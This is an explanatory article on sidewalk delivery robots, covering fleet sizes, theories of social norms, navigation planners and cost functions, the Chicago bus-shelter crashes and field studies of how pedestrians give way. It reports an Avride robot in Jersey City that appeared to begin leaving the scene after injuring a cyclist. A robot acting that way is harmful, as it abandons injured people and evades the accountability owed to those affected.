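# Sidewalk delivery robots and what they show about machines following public social norms

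## The robots, the sidewalk and what a social norm is

A delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food or parcels along sidewalks, driving itself with some human help. Restaurants and supermarkets use the robots for short trips, and customers place orders and unlock the robots by phone. Many US laws and permits call the machine a personal delivery device, or PDD. Most of the people it passes are bystanders who have not chosen to use it.

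Pedestrians share sidewalks without much written law. They rely on social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and think others expect the same of them. A sidewalk robot has to fit in with those rules, and somebody has to turn them into software, tests and penalties. Thousands of robots now work on public streets, so they offer a fairly large natural test of whether a physical machine can behave acceptably among strangers.

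### A delivery from loading to hand-over

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed delivery robots in two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton, for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. They collected about 12 hours of video over three days between August 2022 and March 2023, sometimes ordering a delivery themselves and following the robot for the whole trip. The robots belonged to Starship Technologies, a company founded in Estonia in 2014. Each is a knee-high box on six wheels that weighs about 35 kg and carries cameras, ultrasonic sensors, GPS, lights and a blinking orange flag. The wheel pairs move separately, which helps the robot get over curbs. It travels only inside an area that the company has mapped and fenced off digitally.

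For one coffee order, a café worker unlocked the lid of the robot outside, set the drinks upright, shut the lid and confirmed in an app that the order was ready, all within 36 seconds of video. The robot turned and drove off along the pavements and across the roads. On empty stretches, these robots go faster than walking pace. About 14 minutes into the recording, it had reached its delivery point, which for this service is always a public spot, either the middle of the pavement or a shared court between houses. The researchers unlocked the lid by phone, took out the coffee, closed the lid and confirmed that they had it. The lid locked audibly and the robot moved off. After a delivery, a robot may return to a hub where idle robots stand.

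The customer dealt with the robot for less than two minutes. People along the route encountered it during the rest of the 15 minutes. They had no app to tell them where it was heading or why it had stopped, so they could only watch how it moved.

Other robots differ in size and speed. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource center for walking and cycling, says the robots that Avride runs for Uber Eats in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg), reach speeds of up to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) and stand over four feet tall with their flags. A faster robot, made by RIVR, has four legs with a wheel on each and can climb stairs. The takeaway firm Just Eat tested it in Milton Keynes with a 40-litre cargo bay and a top speed of about 15 km/h, according to IET's *Just Eat expands into autonomous delivery with UK robot trials*. That is roughly three times walking pace, which gives pedestrians much less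 time to work out which way the robot will go, so the manners that suit a slower robot may not suit this one.

### How many robots there are

Three companies publish figures for large fleets in Europe and North America, and Starship's fleet is the biggest. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (April 2026) lists more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries: the United States, the UK, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Estonia and the Czech Republic. By then the company had completed 10 million deliveries, and it reported more than 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 40 per robot.

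On 4 June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its service on US university campuses and move over 1,200 robots, more than a third of its fleet, to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, described campuses as "closed, controlled environments" that had been the right place to start. City sidewalks have a wider mix of people, including small children and people who walk with difficulty, and far fewer of them are likely to be customers. Evidence about how well students got on with the robots may not apply there.

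Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, is the largest of the three companies that grew on American city streets. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported more than 2,000 deployed robots, but only 792 were making deliveries on an average day. The 792 includes indoor robots, since Serve bought a maker of hospital robots in 2026. Reports differ on how many cities it operates in. *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) gives 44 cities in 14 states at the end of March, while *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ: SERV) Bets NVIDIA DRIVE Deal...* (Scott, 2026) gives more than 150 neighborhoods in 20 cities in December. The two counts may use different definitions of a city, or only one may include the hospitals.

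The third company, Coco Robotics of Los Angeles, was running roughly 1,000 robots in April 2026, according to *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026). They worked in Los Angeles, Miami, Chicago, Jersey City, Helsinki and Turku. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery bots can now bring you groceries in these L.A. neighborhoods* (2025) had reported a target of 10,000 more robots during 2026. In November 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026), which ran as partner content, still gave the number built as "more than 1,000".

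The three fleets total about 6,000 robots, though Serve's figures suggest that considerably fewer are out on any given day. Smaller operations add to this total, including Avride's in Jersey City and DoorDash's in Phoenix, which uses the company's own robot, Dot.

Fleets are also starting to overlap. Coco entered the UK in October 2026 with the delivery platform Deliveroo, starting in London's Canary Wharf. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) listed Milton Keynes and Leeds among the next stops. Starship robots were on the pavements of Milton Keynes when Pelikan and her colleagues filmed there, and Just Eat chose the same town for its four-legged robots. In Leeds, Starship has a partnership with Uber Eats for trips of up to two miles, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Residents of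 either place may soon have to learn how several companies' robots behave.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the definition that suits this subject best, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take some rule of behavior and some type of situation, such as stepping aside for a person with a walking frame on a narrow sidewalk. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies there and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

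- They expect that enough other people follow it in such situations. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps would punish them for not doing so. This is a normative expectation.

The preference is conditional, which separates a norm from a habit or a private moral conviction. Someone who steps aside because others do and would think badly of them otherwise is following a norm, whereas someone acting on a conviction would step aside even if nobody else did and nobody cared. Norms can therefore decay, because people have less reason to comply when they stop seeing others comply.

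Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions. Keeping to the right on a busy sidewalk is close to a pure convention, because once most people do it, each person gains by doing the same, whatever anyone thinks of them. Giving way to a slower walker takes a few seconds, so people are somewhat tempted not to. A company has its own reasons to program a delivery robot to keep right, since a robot that meets people head-on gets stuck. But giving way slows the delivery, and the bystander who benefits pays the company nothing.

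A delivery robot does not meet the definition of a norm follower, because nothing in its operation requires beliefs about what others expect of it or a wish to meet those expectations. It can at most comply, in the sense that its movements match what the norm requires. Only people hold the relevant expectations, and it is unsettled whether they expect a robot to move aside for them, or think that others expect them to move aside for a robot. NJDOT BPRC lists "unclear expectations for how delivery robots should behave in shared spaces" among the gaps it found in the research on governing these machines. On Bicchieri's account that gap is serious, because without shared expectations there is not yet a norm for the robot to comply with. The only existing norms are those pedestrians have for one another, which they may or may not extend to a machine.

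### Norms, laws and safety

A robot can break a norm without breaking a law or hurting anyone. On a Monday in late August 2026, several Coco robots bunched together on a Chicago sidewalk, and a runner filmed them. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) mentioned no collision or injury. Coco said an error had caused the robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station. It apologized for the inconvenience and spoke of "being a good neighbor". The robots had taken up room that people expect others to leave free, and Coco evidently thought this called for an apology.

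Unlike social norms, laws are written down by a public authority, and officials can punish a breach even if no bystander minds. A red light at a crossing is a clear sidewalk example, since crossing on red is a breach even when the road is empty, although the legal status of the robots themselves varies from place to place. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on red, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's online catalog of incidents. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and Tallinn's transport company said up to nine passengers were injured.

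Physical safety is about harm to people's bodies, regardless of rules or customs. In October 2025, an Avride robot collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, and the cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. NJDOT BPRC reports that the robot appeared to start leaving the scene immediately, but a bystander stopped it. Driving away did not worsen the fracture, but most people would find it offensive even without knowing what the law requires.

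The three standards can also conflict. A robot that stops abruptly whenever its sensor readings are uncertain may look very safe when judged by its collision count but still be a nuisance to everyone behind it.

### How strangers pass

Norms for passing strangers are hard to write down because people follow them largely through glances. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how two strangers pass on a street. Each looks at the other briefly, enough to show that they have noticed a person there, then looks away when they are about eight feet apart. Goffman called this "civil inattention". The glance acknowledges the other person, and looking away shows that they are not an object of curiosity, fear or hostility. Staring breaks the norm, and so does looking through someone as if they weren't there.

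In *Relations in Public* (1971), Goffman added an account of how walkers steer, treating them as a kind of vehicle. Each walker scans the people ahead while showing where they are going by the angle of their head and shoulders or a slight early step to one side. Two walkers have settled how to pass once each has given a sign clear enough for the other to rely on. When the signs come too late or contradict each other, the walkers end up in the familiar shuffle in which both step the same way.

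A delivery robot can do only part of this. Its cameras may pick up a pedestrian well in advance, but it has no gaze, so the pedestrian cannot tell whether it has detected them. It also has no shoulders to turn, so pedestrians have to judge its course mainly from its movement. Pelikan and colleagues found that most passers-by hardly attended to the robots while quietly adjusting their own steps. It is debatable whether this is civil inattention in Goffman's sense or the way people treat any moving obstacle.

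How people use a sidewalk also changes through the day. Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, distinguish a space, which is physical geometry, from a place, which people make by what they do there. A campus path is nearly empty during classes and crowded between them. Near one school, self-driving shuttle buses kept blocking the road while parents dropped off children, and the parents honked until the operators moved the start of service to after the morning rush. Some customs about waiting are also local. Finnish supermarkets have painted parking areas for delivery robots, while in the UK and Estonia the same robots wait in particular unmarked spots.

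Four norms matter most for the robots:

- Keep moving, or step out of the flow before stopping.
- Leave room for others to get by.
- Give way to people who are less able to do so themselves. A wheelchair user often cannot leave the sidewalk to get around an obstacle, and Gioino reports curbs 14 inches high in one Los Angeles neighborhood where Coco operates.
- Wait your turn, at a crossing or a narrow gap as much as in a line.

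None of these holds without exception. William H. Whyte, who filmed street life in New York in the 1970s, found that people who stopped to talk mostly did so in the middle of the pedestrian flow. Others walked around them and rarely seemed to mind. People might react very differently to a robot that stood in the same spot for as long, so copying what people do will not be enough to make a robot acceptable.

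Three practical questions remain. How can engineers and cities specify a norm for a machine when the people who follow it could not state it fully and would make exceptions if they tried? How can anyone test whether a robot complies when the right action depends on who is there and what they expect? And who enforces the norm? A pedestrian who blocks the way usually moves after a hard look or an "excuse me", but a hard look has no effect on a robot, and the people who could change its behavior are somewhere else.

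## How a robot and its remote operator decide where to go

Engineers write a delivery robot's software in advance, and remote operators watch the robot and sometimes steer it. Together they decide how close it will pass to a stranger and how long it will wait for one.

### The control loop

While the robot drives, its software repeats a cycle. It reads the sensors, works out where the robot is and predicts where nearby people will go. Then a program called the planner picks a path, and the software sends a command to the wheels. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the usual rate at around ten cycles a second or more. At 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), a robot rolls about 22 cm in a tenth of a second.

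A delivery robot first senses its surroundings. In its annual report for 2025, Serve Robotics lists cameras, ultrasonic sensors, which time the echo of a sound pulse, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Starship's robots have 12 cameras each and also use radar, according to Vision Systems Design's *mobile robots use machine vision to deliver food*. Neural networks then label what the sensors pick up as sidewalk, traffic signal, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. The Robot Report describes how Starship's engineers give their network a hint about whether the robot is on a sidewalk or a road crossing. They also have to work with modest computing power, because a cheap battery-powered robot can't carry the strongest graphics processors.

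Next the robot has to locate itself on a map. Satellite positioning can be off by several meters among tall buildings, which is enough to confuse the sidewalk with the road, so companies rely on their own maps. Toby Snuggs, who works for a firm that delivers on Uber Eats, says in ASME's *Autonomous Robot Deliveries* that one robot typically does the mapping and the rest of the fleet shares the result. Starship's maps show features such as curb cuts, according to ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods*. Heinla, Starship's chief executive, told Digital Trends that many existing maps were no use because they are made for humans, who already know which part of a road to walk on. Whoever marks where a robot may drive therefore builds some sidewalk manners into the system before the robot meets any pedestrians.

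Crowds can also make a robot lose track of its position. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes this happening when people block the landmarks the robot relies on.

Pedestrians' movements are hard to predict. A simple method assumes that each person will keep their present speed and direction, with a margin of error that grows the further ahead the software looks. A person walking at 1.3 m per second covers about 4 m in three seconds, and in that time may stop at a shop window or turn to a friend. The planning software compares movements the robot could make over the next few seconds. The robot carries out only the start of the best one, then plans again with fresh sensor readings. This cycle of planning and replanning, called receding horizon control, lets the robot correct a bad guess about a pedestrian fairly quickly, provided its sensors have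 detected that person.

### When a person takes over

Serve's remote operators watch video from the robots and help at some street crossings or when a robot cannot get through. If a robot has a flat battery or a broken part, a worker goes out to fetch the robot. In some environments the robots can drive without constant supervision, so one operator can oversee several deliveries at once. Serve gives this as a reason its costs are lower than those of competitors who steer their robots remotely.

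Snuggs gives the example of a fallen tree blocking the sidewalk. The robot stops and alerts an operator, who helps it find a way around. Snuggs also says the firm's robots drive themselves more than 99 percent of the time, though the video does not cover how the firm calculates this. If the figure refers to distance, operators could steer for up to 15 m of a 1.5 km trip, enough to cross one wide street. They could therefore be steering during many of the moments that matter most to other people, even if they rarely steer.

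Calling for help is practical because the robots are slow. A Starship robot can stop and wait for a person to look at the problem, but a self-driving car on a freeway cannot. However, the robot waits on a sidewalk that other people are using.

Serve also limits what its operators can do. If an operator accidentally steers a robot toward a collision, automatic emergency braking is supposed to override the command. The company argues that robots relying mainly on human oversight can't reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. That argument is partly a sales pitch against rivals, but a crash in Chicago in March 2026 gave it some support.

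### How a norm becomes a number

According to Starship Technologies' *Who we are*, a robot that meets a pedestrian will either steer around them or stop until the route is clear. The planner can choose between the two only by comparing numbers.

One of the best-known attempts to put personal space into numbers comes from research on crowds. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walkers as if forces were acting on them. One force pulls a walker toward their destination, and others push them away from walls and strangers. None of these is a physical push. They stand for the walker's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. The repulsion from another pedestrian comes from this term:

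V(b) = V₀ · exp(−b/σ), with V₀ = 2.1 m²/s² and σ = 0.3 m

Here b is the distance to the other person, adjusted for the room they need for their next step. The strength of the push is the slope of V. If the other person is standing still, b is just the distance between the two, and the push is 7 · exp(−b/0.3) m/s². This is about 1.8 m/s² at a distance of 0.4 m but only 0.13 m/s² at 1.2 m. For comparison, a walker who has stopped and wants to return to a normal 1.34 m/s feels a pull of about 2.7 m/s² toward the destination.

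Helbing and Molnár chose values compatible with empirical data. Their simulated pedestrians formed lanes on a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, much as real ones do. But reproducing crowd behavior does not show how much space each person wants. *Investigation of Pedestrian Dynamics in Circle Antipode Experiments* (2018) uses a later version of the model with a repulsion strength of 2,000 newtons and a fall-off length of 0.08 m, so the repulsion halves about every 5.5 cm, compared with every 21 cm in the original. Researchers have used both versions to simulate pedestrians, so the numbers are partly a modeling choice.

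A robot's planner can use the same exponential shape as a penalty. It scores each possible path with a cost function, a formula in which a lower score is better. A deliberately simple one is:

cost = seconds taken + w · exp(−d/0.5)

The clearance d is the gap in meters between the robot and the nearest person. The weight w is the penalty for passing with no gap, measured in seconds of delay because the first term is in seconds.

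Suppose somebody has stopped at a narrow point on the sidewalk. The robot can squeeze past now, which takes 3 seconds and leaves 0.4 m between them, or wait until the person moves, which takes 8 seconds in all and leaves 1.2 m. The total penalty is 3 + 0.449w for squeezing past and 8 + 0.091w for waiting.

| Weight w | Cost of squeezing past | Cost of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
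| 5 | 5.2 | 8.5 | Squeezes past |
| 14 | 9.3 | 9.3 | Nearly a tie |
| 30 | 16.5 | 10.7 | Waits |

The two costs are equal when 0.359w = 5, so the robot squeezes past whenever w is below about 14. Even with a higher w, the robot won't wait indefinitely. With w at 20, it waits in this case, but it would squeeze past if the wait were going to last more than about 10 seconds.

Real planners use more terms. Cai and colleagues give a general cost function that adds weighted penalties for slow progress, nearby obstacles, socially inappropriate movement, and motion that looks unnatural or is hard to read. It also has hard limits, such as a minimum distance from any person. In the example, a hard limit of 0.5 m would rule out squeezing past, whatever the value of w.

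The mathematics doesn't determine whether w should be 5 or 30. On a commercial robot, the company's engineers choose the value or the method that sets it. Researchers make similar choices. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a study of robots in a university cafeteria, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tuned one planner's limit on collision risk to be "maximally aggressive yet always safe". That is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but it is also a judgment about how much other people should put up with. A delivery company makes the same judgment, and it has a reason to keep w low because a higher w slows deliveries.

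A single value of w also captures the norm poorly, because most people would leave more room for someone with a white cane than for a teenager leaning on a wall. For the robot to do the same, its software must recognize the cane, and someone must have decided in advance that a cane raises w.

### The freezing robot problem

If a cautious company sets w very high and adds strict limits, its robot tends to stop moving in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

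Two people walking side by side toward the robot can leave it no option but to stop. The planner predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there. Those predicted paths take up most of the sidewalk, so every route forward runs into one of them.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it predicts each person's path perfectly. Large prediction errors make each person seem to take up more space, but even with an exact forecast of where the pair would walk if the robot weren't there, the gap between them would still be too narrow. The forecast leaves out how people make room. Two pedestrians who see someone coming usually shift a little, and the other person shifts too. Trautman calls this joint collision avoidance, and a planner that leaves it out will freeze in any crowd that is dense enough.

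Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. The software generates many possible futures, each with a path for the robot and one for every nearby person. It gives less weight to futures in which the robot and a person, or two people, come too close. It then picks the most likely future, moves the robot one step along its path in that future, and repeats the process. The predictions now include gaps that people would open for the robot. Engineers still have to choose a safety margin and how strictly to apply it.

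Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months they completed 488 runs with a robot that had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of someone, neither was making way for the other, and a supervisor had to stop the robot.

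- The planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs. It often crept along the walls looking for a clear path.
- The planner that expected people to cooperate was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs.
- A version that also estimated where people were heading was unsafe in 19 percent of 108 runs.
- A simple planner that only slowed down or stopped was always safe, but it could not make progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square meter.

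Six people who took turns steering the robot by remote control did better than the software at every crowd density. This is some support for having remote operators, but these six could see the robot and the crowd directly, while a delivery company's operator usually has only video.

The gap between the planners is large, but the test conditions were favorable. The robot was slow and wore a sun hat, overhead cameras tracked the diners, and signs at the doors warned people about it. The supervisor also stayed within a few meters, which probably affected how people behaved. Few sidewalks are as crowded as that cafeteria. At 0.55 people per square meter, a sidewalk 2 m wide would have one person roughly every 90 cm. But two people walking side by side can block a narrow sidewalk even when it isn't crowded.

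The cooperative planner also relies on other people moving. Students carrying lunch trays can easily step aside, but a wheelchair user between a wall and a high curb may not be able to. If they can't and the planner assumes they will, the robot will drive up close and wait. A method meant to keep the robot from freezing can therefore make it push toward people who can't move, unless the software also predicts who is able to make room.

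When the cooperative robot in the cafeteria found no way forward, it turned on the spot while its software searched for a gap. Trautman and colleagues thought this helped because people can't easily tell whether a completely stopped robot is waiting or switched off. One diner noticed the behavior and kept stepping in front of the robot as it turned. On the street, a robot that can't find a way forward usually stops, and a remote operator resolves the problem.

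### Learning from people

Engineers can also try to work out the weights from how people walk. In inverse reinforcement learning, software searches for the weights that would make recorded paths score better than any alternative. If recorded walkers in the example above always waited the extra 5 seconds, the method would return a w above 14. Trautman's thesis describes early work of this kind. One group learned how pedestrians move around an office and then had a robot choose routes that disturbed their expected paths as little as possible. Another group learned from human data how people avoid each other, but tested this in a laboratory with just one robot and one person, who followed a script.

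This makes the choice of w less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose whose walking to record. Recordings of brisk commuters would probably teach a robot to pass closer to people than recordings made outside a hospital. And if all the walkers in the data are human, the robot learns what people accept from each other, which may differ from what they accept from a robot.

Other planners skip the weights and learn to turn camera images directly into a path by copying demonstrations. They can pick up habits nobody wrote down, but a demonstration contains only the action, not the reason for it. If a walker steps onto the grass to let a stroller by, a robot that copies the step may learn that grass is a good place to drive.

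Vision-language models might give a robot some of the social reasons for choosing one route over another. These neural networks learn from images and text together, so they can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Such a model may recognize a line of people outside a bakery as a queue, where an ordinary planner would register only a row of obstacles.

The model answers slowly, with a delay that Cai and colleagues put at anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. At 5 miles per hour, a robot travels about 4.5 m during a two-second delay. Designers therefore tend to have the model set a short-term goal, a limit or the cost weights, while a fast controller keeps using the latest settings until new ones arrive. In the example above, the model could raise w when a person with a cane comes into view.

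Some designs give the model a narrower job. An ordinary planner first generates several collision-free paths and draws them on the camera image, and the model picks the one that best suits the social situation. If it picks badly, the robot may be rude but shouldn't hit anyone, as long as the planner has accurate information about where the obstacles are.

### SocialNav

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) describes a recent attempt to combine these methods. Most of the team worked at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company. Their system has two linked parts. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters takes in recent camera images and positions, and it can outline the ground where people may walk and explain a decision in words. A second network uses that model's internal signals to produce the robot's next five waypoints.

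The team trained it on about 7 million examples. Some were paths from internet videos of people exploring cities, from simulations and from real robots. Another 1.2 million were street images on which people had marked where walking is both legal and socially acceptable. They included sidewalks, crosswalks and plazas but not bike lanes, flower beds or ornamental lawns. A larger vision-language model wrote 825,000 step-by-step explanations of navigation decisions.

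After copying these examples, the system went through a round of trial and error in a simulated city, with a reward for good paths. The main part of the reward is a norm turned into a formula:

social reward = 2 / (1 + exp(−(c − c*)/0.5))

Here c is the path's average distance, in meters, from ground where the robot shouldn't be, and c* is the same average for an expert path. A path scores 1 point if its average equals the expert's, 1.46 if it is half a meter greater, and 0.54 if it is half a meter less.

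This formula rewards distance from walls, roads and lawns, so the middle of the walkway scores highest. The expert paths also follow the center lines of walkways. The middle is sensible for avoiding curbs, but the formula doesn't include pedestrians, and on a busy sidewalk the middle may be where a robot is most in the way.

Guo and colleagues compared SocialNav with CityWalker, an earlier system that learned from videos of people walking in cities. The test used nine simulated scenes, including parks, streets and a campus, with 20 trips in each. Three of the measures matter here:

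- The success rate is the share of trips that end within 3 m of the goal with fewer than three collisions.
- The distance compliance rate is the share of the distance traveled that lies on socially acceptable ground. A failed trip scores zero.
- The time compliance rate is the same measure using time instead of distance.

SocialNav had a success rate of 86.1 percent and distance compliance of 82.5 percent, compared with 47.8 and 36.1 percent for CityWalker. Because failed trips score zero, compliance depends on both how often the robot arrived and where it drove. Dividing compliance by success rate gives the share of distance on acceptable ground during successful trips, which was about 96 percent for SocialNav and 76 percent for CityWalker. SocialNav was still clearly better on this measure, but much of its gain in overall compliance came from finishing more trips.

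Adding the labeled data on where people may walk, the written explanations and some general picture questions raised distance compliance from 69.8 to 78.2 percent before any trial and error. Without these additions, trial and error lowered compliance slightly, from 69.8 to 68.1 percent. This suggests that rewarding good behavior helps only when the system can already tell a walkway from a lawn.

Outside the simulator, SocialNav guided a four-legged robot successfully in 51 of 60 trials at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, compared with 37 of 60 for CityWalker, though these trials measured only success.

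These results are good evidence that a robot can learn to keep to walkways, but much weaker evidence that it can learn manners toward people. A trip with two collisions can still count as a success, though either collision might injure somebody on a real sidewalk. The simulated pedestrians were sparse, at most six per 100 m of path, and followed their own routes without making room for the robot, so the test couldn't show whether it cooperates well. Guo and colleagues list wider human conventions, beyond where a robot may drive, as future work.

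### Two bus shelters in Chicago

All these planners depend on knowing where the obstacles are. In March 2026, robots from two companies drove through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart.

The first robot belonged to Serve, and nobody was hurt in its crash. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) places the crash in the West Town neighborhood on 22 March, while Popular Science puts it a day later. In the video Popular Science describes, the robot drives almost halfway past the shelter, then veers toward it and smashes through the panel. It then backs up and later drives away, shaking glass off its lid.

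Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three internal sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Clean glass is hard to detect because light passes through it, so a camera mostly records what is behind it and a laser pulse may not bounce back. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect, and that a rainstorm can wash it clear again.

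Kashani described the company's approach as "Swiss cheese" because each layer of sensing has holes that the next layer should cover. If three sensors failed independently and each missed one obstacle in a hundred, all three would miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But clear glass can defeat several sensors for the same reason, and then the third adds little.

Sound bounces off glass, so Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect it. But Serve's annual report already lists ultrasonic sensors on its robots, so having one is evidently not enough. The sensor's range probably matters, as does how the software responds when one sensor detects an obstacle and the others don't.

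The planner treats glass that no sensor has detected as free space. No value of w would have helped, because a path through the panel carried no penalty. But the missed glass doesn't explain why the robot turned toward the shelter, and neither does Kashani's account.

Coco's crash, on 24 March near North Avenue and Larrabee Street, had a different cause. *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, in Government Technology, reports that the company first called it a rare event and began an internal investigation. Some people online suspected a new system that Coco was introducing for locating its robots from camera images, but Coco told Popular Science that the cause was unrelated to location. Carl Hansen, its head of government relations, later said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around one of the shelter's posts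 and through the shelter. He said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction".

The operator, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, therefore made a mistake while relying on much the same poor view of the glass as the software had. An emergency brake like Serve's might not have prevented it, because the brake also has to detect an obstacle before it can override the operator.

Serve then changed its software so that robots slow down near bus shelters, and updated its perception software and hardware, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Coco told its operators that robots must never go through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training.

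Serve's rule reduces the harm from a failure the company may not have fully fixed. At half the speed, a robot hits with a quarter of the energy and has more time to detect the glass panel, but the glass is no easier to see. The rule applies automatically wherever the robot identifies a shelter nearby. Coco's rule removes the danger if operators remember to follow it.

Coco's rule also happens to match good manners. People stand and sit in bus shelters, and most would object to a robot driving through even if there were no glass. Probably nobody had written this down because pedestrians don't need to be told. If Coco's operators had had such a rule for the sake of the people waiting, it would also have protected the glass.

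Rules written after a failure tend to cover only that kind of failure. Both of these rules concern bus shelters, but shop doors, glass railings and phone booths can be just as hard to detect. Kumar said of such surprises that "there are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong". Coco says it had driven more than a million miles of deliveries before it first hit a structure like this, so a company that adds prohibitions only after crashes could be adding them for a very long time.

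A software update can change thousands of robots at once, which gives fleets an advantage over people, who each have to learn the rules of the sidewalk separately. But Serve's update reached only Serve's robots. If both companies' operators had received an instruction on 23 March to keep robots out of bus shelters, the second crash would probably not have happened.

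## Who gives way when robots and pedestrians meet

In the California cafeteria, the planners that made the most progress through a crowd depended on diners making room. Field studies in England and South Korea describe much the same behavior on ordinary sidewalks, where a pedestrian about to get in a robot's way usually slows, stops or changes course to let it pass. It is much less clear how often this happens, because the studies that describe the encounters best don't count them, and the available counts are small.

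### Encounters on English pavements

Pelikan and colleagues filmed with two cameras at once, a phone for close shots and an action camera for wide ones. This may be why *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025), a closer analysis of the same fieldwork, gives the total as about 6 hours instead of 12. Pelikan also spent a week in Tallinn taking field notes to check what the other two had seen in England. The team then went through the recordings moment by moment, using a method sociologists developed for studying conversation. This method is good at showing who moved first and what they were responding to, but not how common an event is.

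In one ten-second clip, a worker bringing food to a restaurant is setting out traffic cones by an open basement door as a robot approaches. The worker looks at the robot and pulls a trolley back. The robot stops and turns right, and the worker draws the trolley further in. The robot twitches left, then makes a larger right turn that takes it toward the trolley, so the worker pulls in the front end as well. The worker goes back to the cones only when the robot has room to pass. Meanwhile, other pedestrians change course to get around the robot.

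Another clip shows a person pushing a stroller toward a robot. The robot moves into the middle of the pavement to get around a bin with rubbish bags piled against it. The person has already moved toward the shop fronts, but the robot keeps drifting that way, so they pull in tighter and stop. The robot straightens out and drives past. The person blows out their cheeks in exasperation before moving on. Reeves and colleagues point out that people in England would normally let someone with a stroller go first where space is tight.

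At the entrance to a shopping center, one pedestrian walks quickly across a robot's path and the robot brakes hard. A second pedestrian, who had stopped for the robot, takes the braking as an offer to go ahead and sets off. The robot then starts moving again toward the second pedestrian, who hurries out of the way. A person in the robot's place would probably have noticed the second pedestrian waiting and either let them through or clearly signaled before moving again.

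Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street effectively let the robots pass by making many small adjustments like these, but warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". One window cleaner they filmed stopped work and stepped aside for a robot, which then seemed to slow down, perhaps because the path had narrowed. The cleaner said "Hurry up" and gave it a little kick. He or she had readily made room but expected the robot to use it promptly, as a person would.

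In most of the clips that Reeves and colleagues describe, the robot responds to people by braking at some point. But a robot that stops in somebody's path hasn't given way, because they still have to walk around it. In one clip, a robot and a pedestrian head straight for each other on a wide footpath. The robot brakes so hard that its back wheels lift, and the pedestrian swings around it, almost touching. The robot turns aside only after the person it was presumably avoiding has gone.

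We can't tell from these clips how often the robots gave way more gracefully, because the researchers chose moments when people and robots came close. They also couldn't tell whether software or a remote operator was driving, and they worked in only two towns, where robots had been running for at least two years. In *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, Reeves describes a funded study of new delivery robots in Stockholm, which may provide evidence from another country.

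### Two districts of Seoul

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) followed delivery robots on foot for a week in each of two Seoul districts. The first was a business district with about 650,000 daily commuters and visitors, where two to five robots usually worked at a time. The second was a newer, calmer area of homes and offices on the edge of the city. Robots had been operating in both for more than a year, so Cheon and Shin expected the novelty to have worn off.

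In both districts people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid them. When someone blocked the path, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Many pedestrians in the business district were on their phones and didn't look down, so they often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment. According to a footnote, these findings are partial because the paper was mainly meant to introduce the method of walking along with robots.

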